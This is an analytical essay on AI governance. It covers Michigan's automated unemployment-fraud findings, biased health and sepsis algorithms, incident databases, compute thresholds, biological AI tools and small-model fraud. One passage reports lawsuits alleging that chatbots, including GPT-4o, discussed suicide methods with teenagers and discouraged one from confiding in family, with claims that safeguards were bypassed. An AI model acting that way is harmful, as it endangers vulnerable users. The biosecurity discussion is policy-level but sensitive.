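In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, known as MiDAS. A contractor had coded the agency's "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, and the system used no machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

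The program compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received a finding of intentional fraud, as did anyone who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to establish intent. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, a demand for payment followed, then seizure of tax refunds, and finally deductions from wages.

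Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims, and the District Court noted in another opinion that some questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer used. One plaintiff had been overpaid $9,355, and the agency added $22,702 in penalties. It sent the notices to her old address and took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

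The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers October 2013 to August 2015, when 49,910 people faced fraud allegations. Reviewers re-examined every fraud penalty that the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent, or about 34,200 |
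| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent, or about 9,900 |

The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, so the full review is the better source. It also found that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The penalty depended on the program's accusation of fraud, which was wrong in these cases.

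The investigators' 44 percent is reason to doubt that human review would solve the problem. According to the District Court, staff who decided cases themselves applied the same logic trees as the program, so they could repeat its error. A consulting firm had advised the agency to let the software only recommend decisions. But under the firm's proposal, an examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

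The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By February 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Governor's Office (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). The average refund was about $520, but the agency had demanded more than $30,000 from some people.

MiDAS is an awkward example for supporters of AI laws because a European version might not count as AI. The preamble of the EU's AI Act excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. Michigan's legislature solved the problem without mentioning AI, by prohibiting fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The case supports regulating what organisations do with software, whatever its size and whether or not it uses machine learning.

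### Errors in systems that learned from data

The Dutch childcare-benefit model, by contrast, was self-learning, according to Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). Van der Geest blames it for family separations and suicides, which goes further than Amnesty, which describes the model as one cause among several. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, and the model could score their applications. It remains unknown how many families officials accused because of a score and would otherwise have left alone.

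Two American studies of hospital software give cleaner measurements, because the researchers could compare the software's scores with what happened to patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had sold the program to hundreds of hospitals. The program uses a regression, a statistical formula fitted to past records, and is tiny compared with modern AI systems.

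Wong and colleagues applied Epic's sepsis model to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It failed to flag 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent. It also raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time. Epic's own documents claimed 76 to 83 percent, and guessing would achieve 50 percent. The study did not count deaths, and doctors often recognise sepsis without an alert, so it is evidence that a widely used product performs poorly, but it does not establish how many patients were harmed.

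*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a different kind of fault in a program that selects patients with complex needs for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high cost as a sign of serious illness. But American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so white patients could rank above sicker Black patients. In the records of one large hospital, correcting the disparity would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

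The program predicted costs well and would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The fault lay in choosing costs as the thing to predict. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, their measure of bias fell by 84 percent. They cite an industry estimate that programs of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year. That figure is for the whole class of products, most of which nobody has tested in the same way.

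### One fault repeated across many cases

A caseworker can be as unfair as any program, but other caseworkers make different mistakes. A fault in a program affects every similar case until somebody changes the program. The total depends on how fast the decisions come and how long the fault lasts:

people wrongly treated = decisions per month × share that are wrong × months until someone stops it − cases corrected on appeal

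In Michigan, the computer alone made about 34,200 wrong findings over 22 months, or roughly 1,550 a month. If the agency had noticed and stopped the errors after three months, the total would have been under 5,000. Appeals did little to help because claimants appealed in only 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases, or about 7 percent, partly because many did not know a case existed.

Detection need not have been slow. If 85 percent of findings are wrong, a random sample of 20 files will contain 17 wrong ones on average, and an official could review 20 files in a few days. In practice, discovery took years and came from outsiders or independent researchers:

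| System | Kind of program | How long it took | Who exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud | Fixed rules | 22 months until the agency stopped, then two years until the full review | Claimants, their lawyers and federal officials |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning risk score | In use from 2013, regulator's report in 2020 | Parents, journalists and the data protection authority |
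| Epic sepsis alert | Regression | Built on records from 2013 to 2015, independent test in 2021 | Researchers at a hospital that used it |
| Health-cost ranking | Cost prediction learned from insurance claims | Patient records from 2013 to 2015, study in 2019 | University researchers |

Sampling case files works when a single file shows the error. It would not have exposed the error in the health-cost program, because each ranking looks reasonable until someone compares the health of Black and white patients with the same score. To make that comparison, a regulator needs access to the data and someone who thinks to do it.

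### Chatbots and self-harm

Very large models can also harm individual people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. He had been using GPT-4o, then one of the company's leading models.

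The Raines allege that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards. A complaint contains only one side's selection from a long record, and a suicide rarely has a single cause, so this is much weaker evidence of causation than Michigan's review of its own files.

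OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them would presumably be in distress even without a chatbot, and some may find ChatGPT helpful. But if its replies made matters worse for one in a thousand of them, that would be about 1,200 people a week.

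These cases do not fit the division between large and small systems. A compute threshold may well cover the model, but tests for hacking or biological weapons will not show how it responds to a desperate teenager. A list of high-risk uses may also miss the harm, since the teenager, not the company, turned a general assistant into a confidant. To catch this harm, a regulator has to monitor how people use a product after its release.

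### What incident databases count

Two public collections try to record AI harms of every kind. Editors of the AI Incident Database log events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it could have.

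Narayanan and Kapoor consider the AI Incident Database valuable but point out that its entries come from news coverage, which is selective and biased. A strange answer from a famous chatbot can make the news the same day, while a claimant who loses benefits because of a questionnaire she never saw may not know that software was involved, and so has nothing to tell a reporter.

Incident counts also don't measure the amount of harm. Such a database could record MiDAS as one incident, although it involved 49,910 people, and a fake video that fooled nobody would also count as one.

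No one can turn the counts into rates either, because no one knows how many times people used AI or were subject to it. If recorded incidents rose from 100 to 150 in a year while use tripled, the number of incidents per use would have halved. Without knowing how much use grew, a reader cannot tell from the counts whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

Even the numerators, the counts of incidents, change after publication. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition. The next edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4 percent, which implies about 149 for 2023. Editors had evidently added older cases in the meantime, so a comparison between a recent year and an earlier one depends on when it is made.

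The databases are good for establishing that a type of harm occurs and for finding cases to investigate, but a government cannot use them to decide how to divide its staff between frontier models and benefit offices. Michigan's review could produce an error rate because it started from all the unappealed fraud penalties, not just those that reached the news. Similar figures would exist for other systems if agencies had to publish how many automated decisions they make, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a related measure, compulsory reporting of adverse events.

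### Does existing law already cover these harms?

Many countries already prohibit discrimination, processing personal data without a lawful basis, and taking someone's money without fair notice. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated whether or not they use AI. The AI Now Institute makes the same point about consumer protection, citing the US Federal Trade Commission's position that its powers already extend to generative AI. One can conclude that governments need only enforce existing laws on AI uses, without adding new ones.

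The law did eventually apply in both benefit scandals. Michigan settled a lawsuit and reviewed its findings, and the Dutch authority issued a fine, but the fine came late. Dutch tax officials kept records of citizens' dual nationality without a lawful basis from at least January 2016 until June 2020, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The authority decided on the fine in November 2021, almost six years after that period began.

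A more recent case involves the same tax administration's Risk Analysis Model, or RAM. It combined tax records with other information about people and companies, including their debts and first and second nationalities, and let officials search and export the results. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) records that in March 2025 the Dutch government published an outside investigation and accepted that the use of RAM had broken the privacy, security and archiving rules of the time. Breaking data rules is less serious than falsely accusing people, so RAM should not count as a second benefits scandal.

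The childcare case does bear on how well existing law works. The authority then pressed the tax administration for a plan to test the tools it uses to select people for checks. The plan arrived on 1 December 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). Although data protection law had applied throughout, the administration was still planning how to test such tools twelve years after the childcare model went into use.

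General laws mostly forbid a bad result and leave the injured person to prove it, which she cannot do if she doesn't know that a program scored her. Rules on particular uses can require a test before the system goes live, a notice that reaches the person, and a reviewer with the authority and information to disagree, all of which were missing in these cases. They can also remove a known source of error. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International calls for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring for law enforcement, a rule that would apply equally to a spreadsheet and a frontier model.

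Someone can be sceptical of licensing frontier models and still support rules for deployed systems. A reviewer of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors discuss recent scholarship, notes that the paper's reasoning does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing. The case for new rules is weaker where an agency has adequate powers but too few people to use them, because a new statute without new inspectors would change little.

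### The burden on adopters

A rule on uses applies to every hospital, bank and employer that adopts a system for a listed purpose, most of which have no AI specialists, whereas a compute threshold burdens a handful of rich developers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan raise this objection to use-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and propose regulating the companies that develop frontier models instead.

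When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on compliance for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, and up to 7,500 more on verification. An organisation using the system would spend 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight. These forecasts came from the institution that wanted the law, and they leave out the cost to a small company of finding out whether the law applies to it.

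Besides the cost, a small adopter may be unable to do what the rule asks. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays and includes another company's voice-recognition model for the doctor's spoken comments. If the voice model makes errors with certain accents, a hospital that bought the tool can report the fault or stop using the tool, but only the supplier can retrain the model. Brown proposes that regulators require information to pass down the supply chain and complaints to pass back up. This is close to AI Now's division of duties, and it weakens Howard's claim that regulating use is enough.

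Broad risk categories create needless burdens. Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be a mistake to label all of hiring, insurance or benefits administration high-risk, because tasks within each field differ so much. A benefits office, for example, may use one program to decide claims and another only to convert scanned forms into text. They also warn against a simple legal distinction between automated and human decisions, because an organisation would then get no credit for new and better forms of oversight.

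Legislators can answer much of this by drafting narrowly. Michigan prohibited fraud findings based solely on a computer match but left the agency free to automate its other work. Duties can also grow with the number of people affected and the seriousness of the decision, so that a clinic with one scheduling program has to do almost nothing. Legislators must also weigh the cost of oversight against the cost of going without it. The $20.8 million that Michigan refunded would have paid for a year of human oversight at about 2,600 to 4,200 organisations, based on the Commission's estimate of what oversight costs and treating a dollar as roughly equal to a euro.

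The burden on government is harder to reduce. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that protecting society downstream requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting partly because the executive branch can do it alone. A regulator of deployed systems must deal with thousands of organisations. Many of these are public bodies that, like Michigan's agency and the Dutch tax administration, may not know that anything is wrong.

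## The case that some small models could cause a catastrophe

A small model could cause a catastrophe in two ways. A specialised scientific model might help a trained biologist make something much more dangerous than she could have made without it. Or a small general-purpose model running on a private computer might have abilities that only the largest models had a year or two earlier. Supporters of compute thresholds and supporters of rules on use both tend to assume that a small system does limited harm in any single event. The first group expects small models to lack the most dangerous abilities, and the second mostly has in mind systems that harm one claimant or patient at a time.

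In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) defined small models as those that fall below compute thresholds and that many more people can afford to train, run and alter. Kembery argued that they would be hard to regulate because regulators could no longer count on there being only a few developers with huge, easily found data centres. Kembery also cautioned that progress in shrinking models might level off.

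### Models trained on biological data

Proteins and DNA are long chains made of a few kinds of chemical unit. A model can learn patterns in these chains much as a language model learns patterns in text. It can then predict what a change to a chain will do, or propose a new chain with a desired property. Researchers use such models to develop drugs and vaccines, but the same abilities could in principle help someone make a disease more contagious or deadly.

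Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, distinguishes this danger from that of chatbots. A chatbot might enable more people to attempt a biological attack by explaining what they do not know, whereas a model of biological sequences might make an attack or a laboratory accident more devastating. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes the same distinction and treats it as an open question whether compute is a good guide to what biological tools can do.

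A biological model's abilities depend heavily on its data. A general model trains mostly on prose, computer code and other material unrelated to proteins, whereas a protein model trains only on proteins. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) describe the type of training data as closely tied to a model's abilities, including those that worry biosecurity experts. Adding compute seems to help less than it does with language models. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, the gains from scale in biology are modest or inconsistent, and experts suspect that a shortage of data is the cause. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that the compute used for biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

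### The threshold of 10²³ operations

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain models to report to the US government on their safety tests and security. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered models that took more than 10²³ operations if developers had trained them on "primarily biological sequence data", according to *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

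The definition doesn't explain the lower number, but the size of biological models at the time suggests a reason. The largest in Epoch AI's data, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, was trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the general threshold. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered no biological models. The lower threshold of 10²³, roughly the training compute of the small Gemma 3 model, covered xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen other biological models were within a factor of ten of it.

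The word "primarily" left a gap. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, which at roughly 300 tokens each come to about two trillion tokens, or a fifth of the total. A developer could train such a model on all of these sequences without having to report it, because the lower threshold would not apply to a model trained mostly on other data, and the model would stay below the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet a developer who trained a smaller model on fewer proteins, and nothing else, would have to report it once training took more than 10²³ FLOP.

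President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) had already proposed a rule that depends more on the content of the data. It would cover models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large compute, for example above 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. No known biological model comes near 10²⁶ operations, so for now the rule would cover models only through the clause on sensitive data. This seems the better design, although someone would have to decide which data are sensitive and keep the list up to date.

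### How many biological tools are dangerous?

The most detailed assessment comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 of these "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needs a closer look), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. More than 60 percent of the Red tools are open source, so their developers cannot withdraw them.

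The researchers chose the 57 from the most advanced tools, so 13 in 57 does not estimate the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. A Red rating also does not establish that anyone could cause an outbreak with the tool. Steph Guerra, lead author of a later RAND report on AI and biological weapons, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She was more worried about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

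Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models. Only 3.2 percent have any documented safeguard against misuse, or 1.4 percent if the frontier language models are excluded. The risk is smaller than these figures suggest, because some models, such as one that helps design an industrial enzyme, may need no safeguard. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of its data from published papers, so it would miss precautions that developers never wrote about.

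According to Epoch AI, universities produced most of the models, and the known training runs range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the largest used about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model. Zakaria counts developers of the full set of tools in 76 countries and developers of the 57 most advanced in 24. The argument that a regulator can cheaply oversee a handful of rich companies therefore does not apply to biology.

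### What present law covers

The European Union's AI Act names biological risks as a concern but may not cover these models. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, published guidelines on which models those are. Hopkins reports that a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. ESM3-large, a protein model on sale in the EU, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, but it generates protein sequences rather than language, images or video, so it seems not to qualify.

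Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suggests two remedies. The AI Office could declare that protein sequences are a language, or it could use a clause for models that are exceptionally general and perform many distinct tasks well. The second looks sounder, because the first depends on a metaphor that a court might not accept. Neither would change much by itself, because ESM3-large was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have to keep documentation but would face the stricter safety duties only if regulators designated the model individually. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit, does not mention biological design.

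American rules leave a similar gap. The thresholds in California and New York are a hundred times higher than the largest known biological training run. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily submit new "covered frontier models" to government agencies for a 30-day review before release, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The order does not address small protein models published by university laboratories.

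### Laboratory skill and materials

Sceptics reply that a design on a computer is still far from a working pathogen. Obtaining materials, producing the organism and testing it all take equipment and practice. *Can’t quite develop that dangerous pathogen?*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists written when chatbots were less capable, said that hands-on laboratory knowledge was difficult if not impossible to convey through a chatbot. The 2026 trial with novices, in which language models made no significant difference to laboratory work, supports this view. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, agrees that laboratories, trained staff, equipment and suppliers still hinder misuse, but thinks these barriers are weakening.

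The reply is convincing about a lone amateur. It is less convincing about a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill, might gain from a better design, and would get the most help from a specialised model. There are far fewer trained biologists than amateurs, and presumably very few of these biologists want to start an epidemic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many do, so the probability of such an attack remains a matter of judgement. Technical and counter-terrorism experts who took part in an exercise run by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, judged its fictional AI-assisted pandemic plausible, which is relevant but doesn't establish how likely one is.

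A large model can also make a small one easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, explains that many biological tools require command-line skills, correctly prepared data and an expert to interpret the output. An agent built on a frontier model could help with each step, and early tests found that agents can already choose among such tools and begin to operate them. This removes an obstacle for biologists who cannot program, but it does not give anyone laboratory experience.

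The division between large and small systems is less clear when an attacker uses a frontier model's agent to run a small biological tool. A regulator who tested only the model, or only the tool, might find neither especially dangerous. A frontier company can monitor what its agents do, but the developer of a downloaded tool usually cannot monitor how it is used. Overseeing the largest systems may therefore reduce some of the risk from small ones, as long as the attacker needs an agent that a company controls.

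### Fraud and disinformation on consumer hardware

The evidence on compact general models comes mainly from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at RAND. Puri defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces this to 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold.

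Puri first collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them were below. For models averaging above 35 percent, that size dropped about tenfold in a year.

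The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, but the figure of ten is a poor guide to how fast dangerous abilities spread. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 percent, so 35 percent was never a frontier score. The newest Llama model from Meta in the data is version 3.3, from December 2024. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests without making them more useful. His measure can also fall because people upload more small models that clear the bar, even if the best small models have not improved.

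Puri then estimated the compute that four harmful campaigns would need if small models produced the material. He based their scale on real cases:

- an email fraud in 2015 that cost the American company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which people have used for extortion
- fraud by telephone with a cloned voice
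- about 65,000 posts by automated accounts around the Brexit referendum

Puri measured how much of the capacity of a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, was used by models for text, images and speech. He then varied his assumptions thousands of ways to estimate a range for the computing power each campaign would need. He widened the ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for steps he had left out and for more efficient software. Most of each range was within the capacity of a single V100 or of the M2 Ultra, a chip that Apple puts in desktop computers. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates required.

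A rough calculation for the Brexit case confirms how little compute is involved. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token. At the top of Puri's assumptions, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters would take

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100,000 × 100) = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about half an hour on one A100 at its rated speed. At the bottom of his assumptions the total is 10¹⁶ FLOP.

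A threshold on training compute does not affect such campaigns, because the attacker downloads a finished model and only runs it. Governments could instead limit access to computing power, as American export controls on chips do. Puri tested that idea by estimating how much compute five ordinary tasks use. The table compares these estimates with the calculation for the Brexit posts, without his tenfold margin.

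| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening email for 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| **Writing the Brexit posts** | **10,000 to 600,000** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |

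Puri writes that each of the five tasks needs more compute than any of the campaigns, but the table does not support this for call transcription or email screening. The email figure also appears to contain an error. The preprint gives 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million. Correcting this would raise the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, which only reaches the bottom of the range for the posts.

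His policy conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some harmful and legitimate uses fall under the same limit. Any limit low enough to stop the posts would also stop the training of an ordinary recommendation engine and probably much protein research. Most of the people affected would be legitimate users.

### Serious harm or catastrophe?

The campaigns Puri describes are serious, but most fall far below the level of catastrophe. Ubiquiti's loss was less than a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition. American losses to business email fraud reached $2.9 billion in 2023, according to FBI figures that Puri cites, but that total combines many separate frauds, and criminals committed such frauds long before they had language models. The Brexit posts might have mattered more than any sum of money if they had changed the result, but a count of posts can't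 establish that they did.

The two oldest cases also show a limit of the method. The attackers in both managed without modern language models, so a shortage of compute cannot have held such people back. Puri assumes that the email fraudsters already have access to the company's accounts, which may be the hardest part. He also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models below 30 billion parameters could carry out the campaigns. His simulations show that producing the material would be cheap, but not how often it would deceive anyone.

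Other studies that Puri cites suggest that a small model would sometimes be capable enough to cause harm. In one, models with as few as seven billion parameters were about as persuasive on political questions as many larger ones. In two others, people recognised fake images or voices from small models only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. DeepNude, a variant of a small image model, is direct evidence of harm. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week.

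Puri mentions that designing a deadly pathogen might take little compute, but he did not simulate this. A small model could also cause a catastrophe if it could attack critical infrastructure as well as the best models of 2026 can attack test networks, but the preprint contains no evidence that any small model can. That could change, depending on how quickly such abilities spread to smaller models. For now, the argument is stronger for biological models, because their danger does not depend on matching the most capable models.

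### Remedies that do not depend on model size

A regulator can test what a model can do, however little compute was used to build it. Puri supports such tests but warns that they need expert staff, go out of date quickly and give developers a reason to build models that do badly on the test but well elsewhere. With more than a thousand biological tools available, a regulator would also have to choose which to test. RAND is building an observatory to rate new tools continuously, which could narrow the list to a few dozen.

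The results of biological tests would be harder to interpret than those of hacking tests. The AI Security Institute can build a network and observe whether a model takes it over, but no responsible laboratory would make a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes biological capability as harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. SecureBio also points out that biological threats replicate themselves, so a regulator may have no chance to learn from a first mistake.

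Controlling data is attractive because data seem to limit biological models more than compute does. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, and of the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences from their training data. But Epoch AI notes that when a model's parameters are public, anyone with the missing data can restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. Excluding viruses may also achieve little if a model can learn the same patterns from other organisms, which share ancestry with viruses. And 46 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey were released with their training data, which nobody can now withdraw. Data controls are therefore most useful for sensitive results that researchers have not yet published.

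Fraud calls for different measures. Developers can add filters that block harmful requests or watermarks that identify a model's output. But filters miss requests that look legitimate, and users of an open-weight model can remove many such protections. Puri also proposes software that detects cloned voices, better incident reporting and training to help people recognise deception. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor preferred email filters to restrictions on models. However, Puri cites surveys in which organisations struggle to pay for them.

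In biology, defence after the event is much harder. Puri observes that designing and releasing a pathogen may be easier than developing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. That strengthens the case for controlling materials, and above all for screening orders of synthetic DNA. In screening, the companies that make the DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a frontier model, a small protein model or a textbook.

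According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the US government's 2025 plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences, and would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Buyers without federal money would remain outside the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, which also recommends screening, cites a June 2026 open letter that calls for making it mandatory. Some suppliers do not screen, and the Forum reports that improved software detects some, but not all, of the dangerous sequences that AI tools have rewritten, so the software needs constant updating. Even so, of the measures proposed for biology, screening depends least on regulators predicting which model will be dangerous.

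## Whether training compute identifies the dangerous models

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are generally more dangerous than the models below it. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They said regulators should use it as an "initial filter" to decide which developers must report to the government and test their models, and then base the safeguards on the test results. Developers may have to take a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, but they should be able to drop them if the model proves harmless.

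Heim and Koessler admit that the link between compute and danger is indirect. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, so many models could be exceptions. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with part of that problem.

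They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address discrimination in hiring or public services with rules on how AI is used, and would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size. Van der Geest would still consider compute alongside other evidence, so she disagrees with them less than one might expect.

### Measuring and checking compute

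Much of the case for compute is practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and calculate it afterwards from the use of chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, calculates the compute used in one stage of training an earlier model from the same project. Sixteen chips, each rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, ran at 30 percent of that speed for 10,674 seconds (about three hours), using 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger of the two main models used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP across all stages. Even if its chips had run at full speed, the total would have been 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the European threshold, so an error about the chips' efficiency could not have changed the model's legal status.

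Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company knows how much its customers use its chips, and can confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data. But such checks are still mostly hypothetical, and regulators largely have to trust what developers tell them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming that a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed every relevant training run.

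Deciding which computation to count is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count computation spent on an experimental technique that didn't improve the model. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its total keeps rising. The answers could change the status of a model just below the threshold, but not of one at a fourteenth of it.

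### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, was one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In July 2024 she argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her paper, separates two objections to using compute as a measure of risk. One is that more compute does not reliably produce a more capable model, because developers can also improve a model with cleaner data, better designs and fine-tuning. The other is that a more capable model is not necessarily riskier, because risk also depends on the training data, the setting where people use the model and its developer's safety work. The primer contrasts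 compute with birth weight, a measure for which doctors have good evidence of the link to harm.

The primer's evidence for the first objection is that Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama 3 8B also took about a fifth as much compute to train. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for about 3.5 trillion. But comparing a new model with an old one mainly shows that a fixed threshold will become outdated, not that compute matters little among models of the same date.

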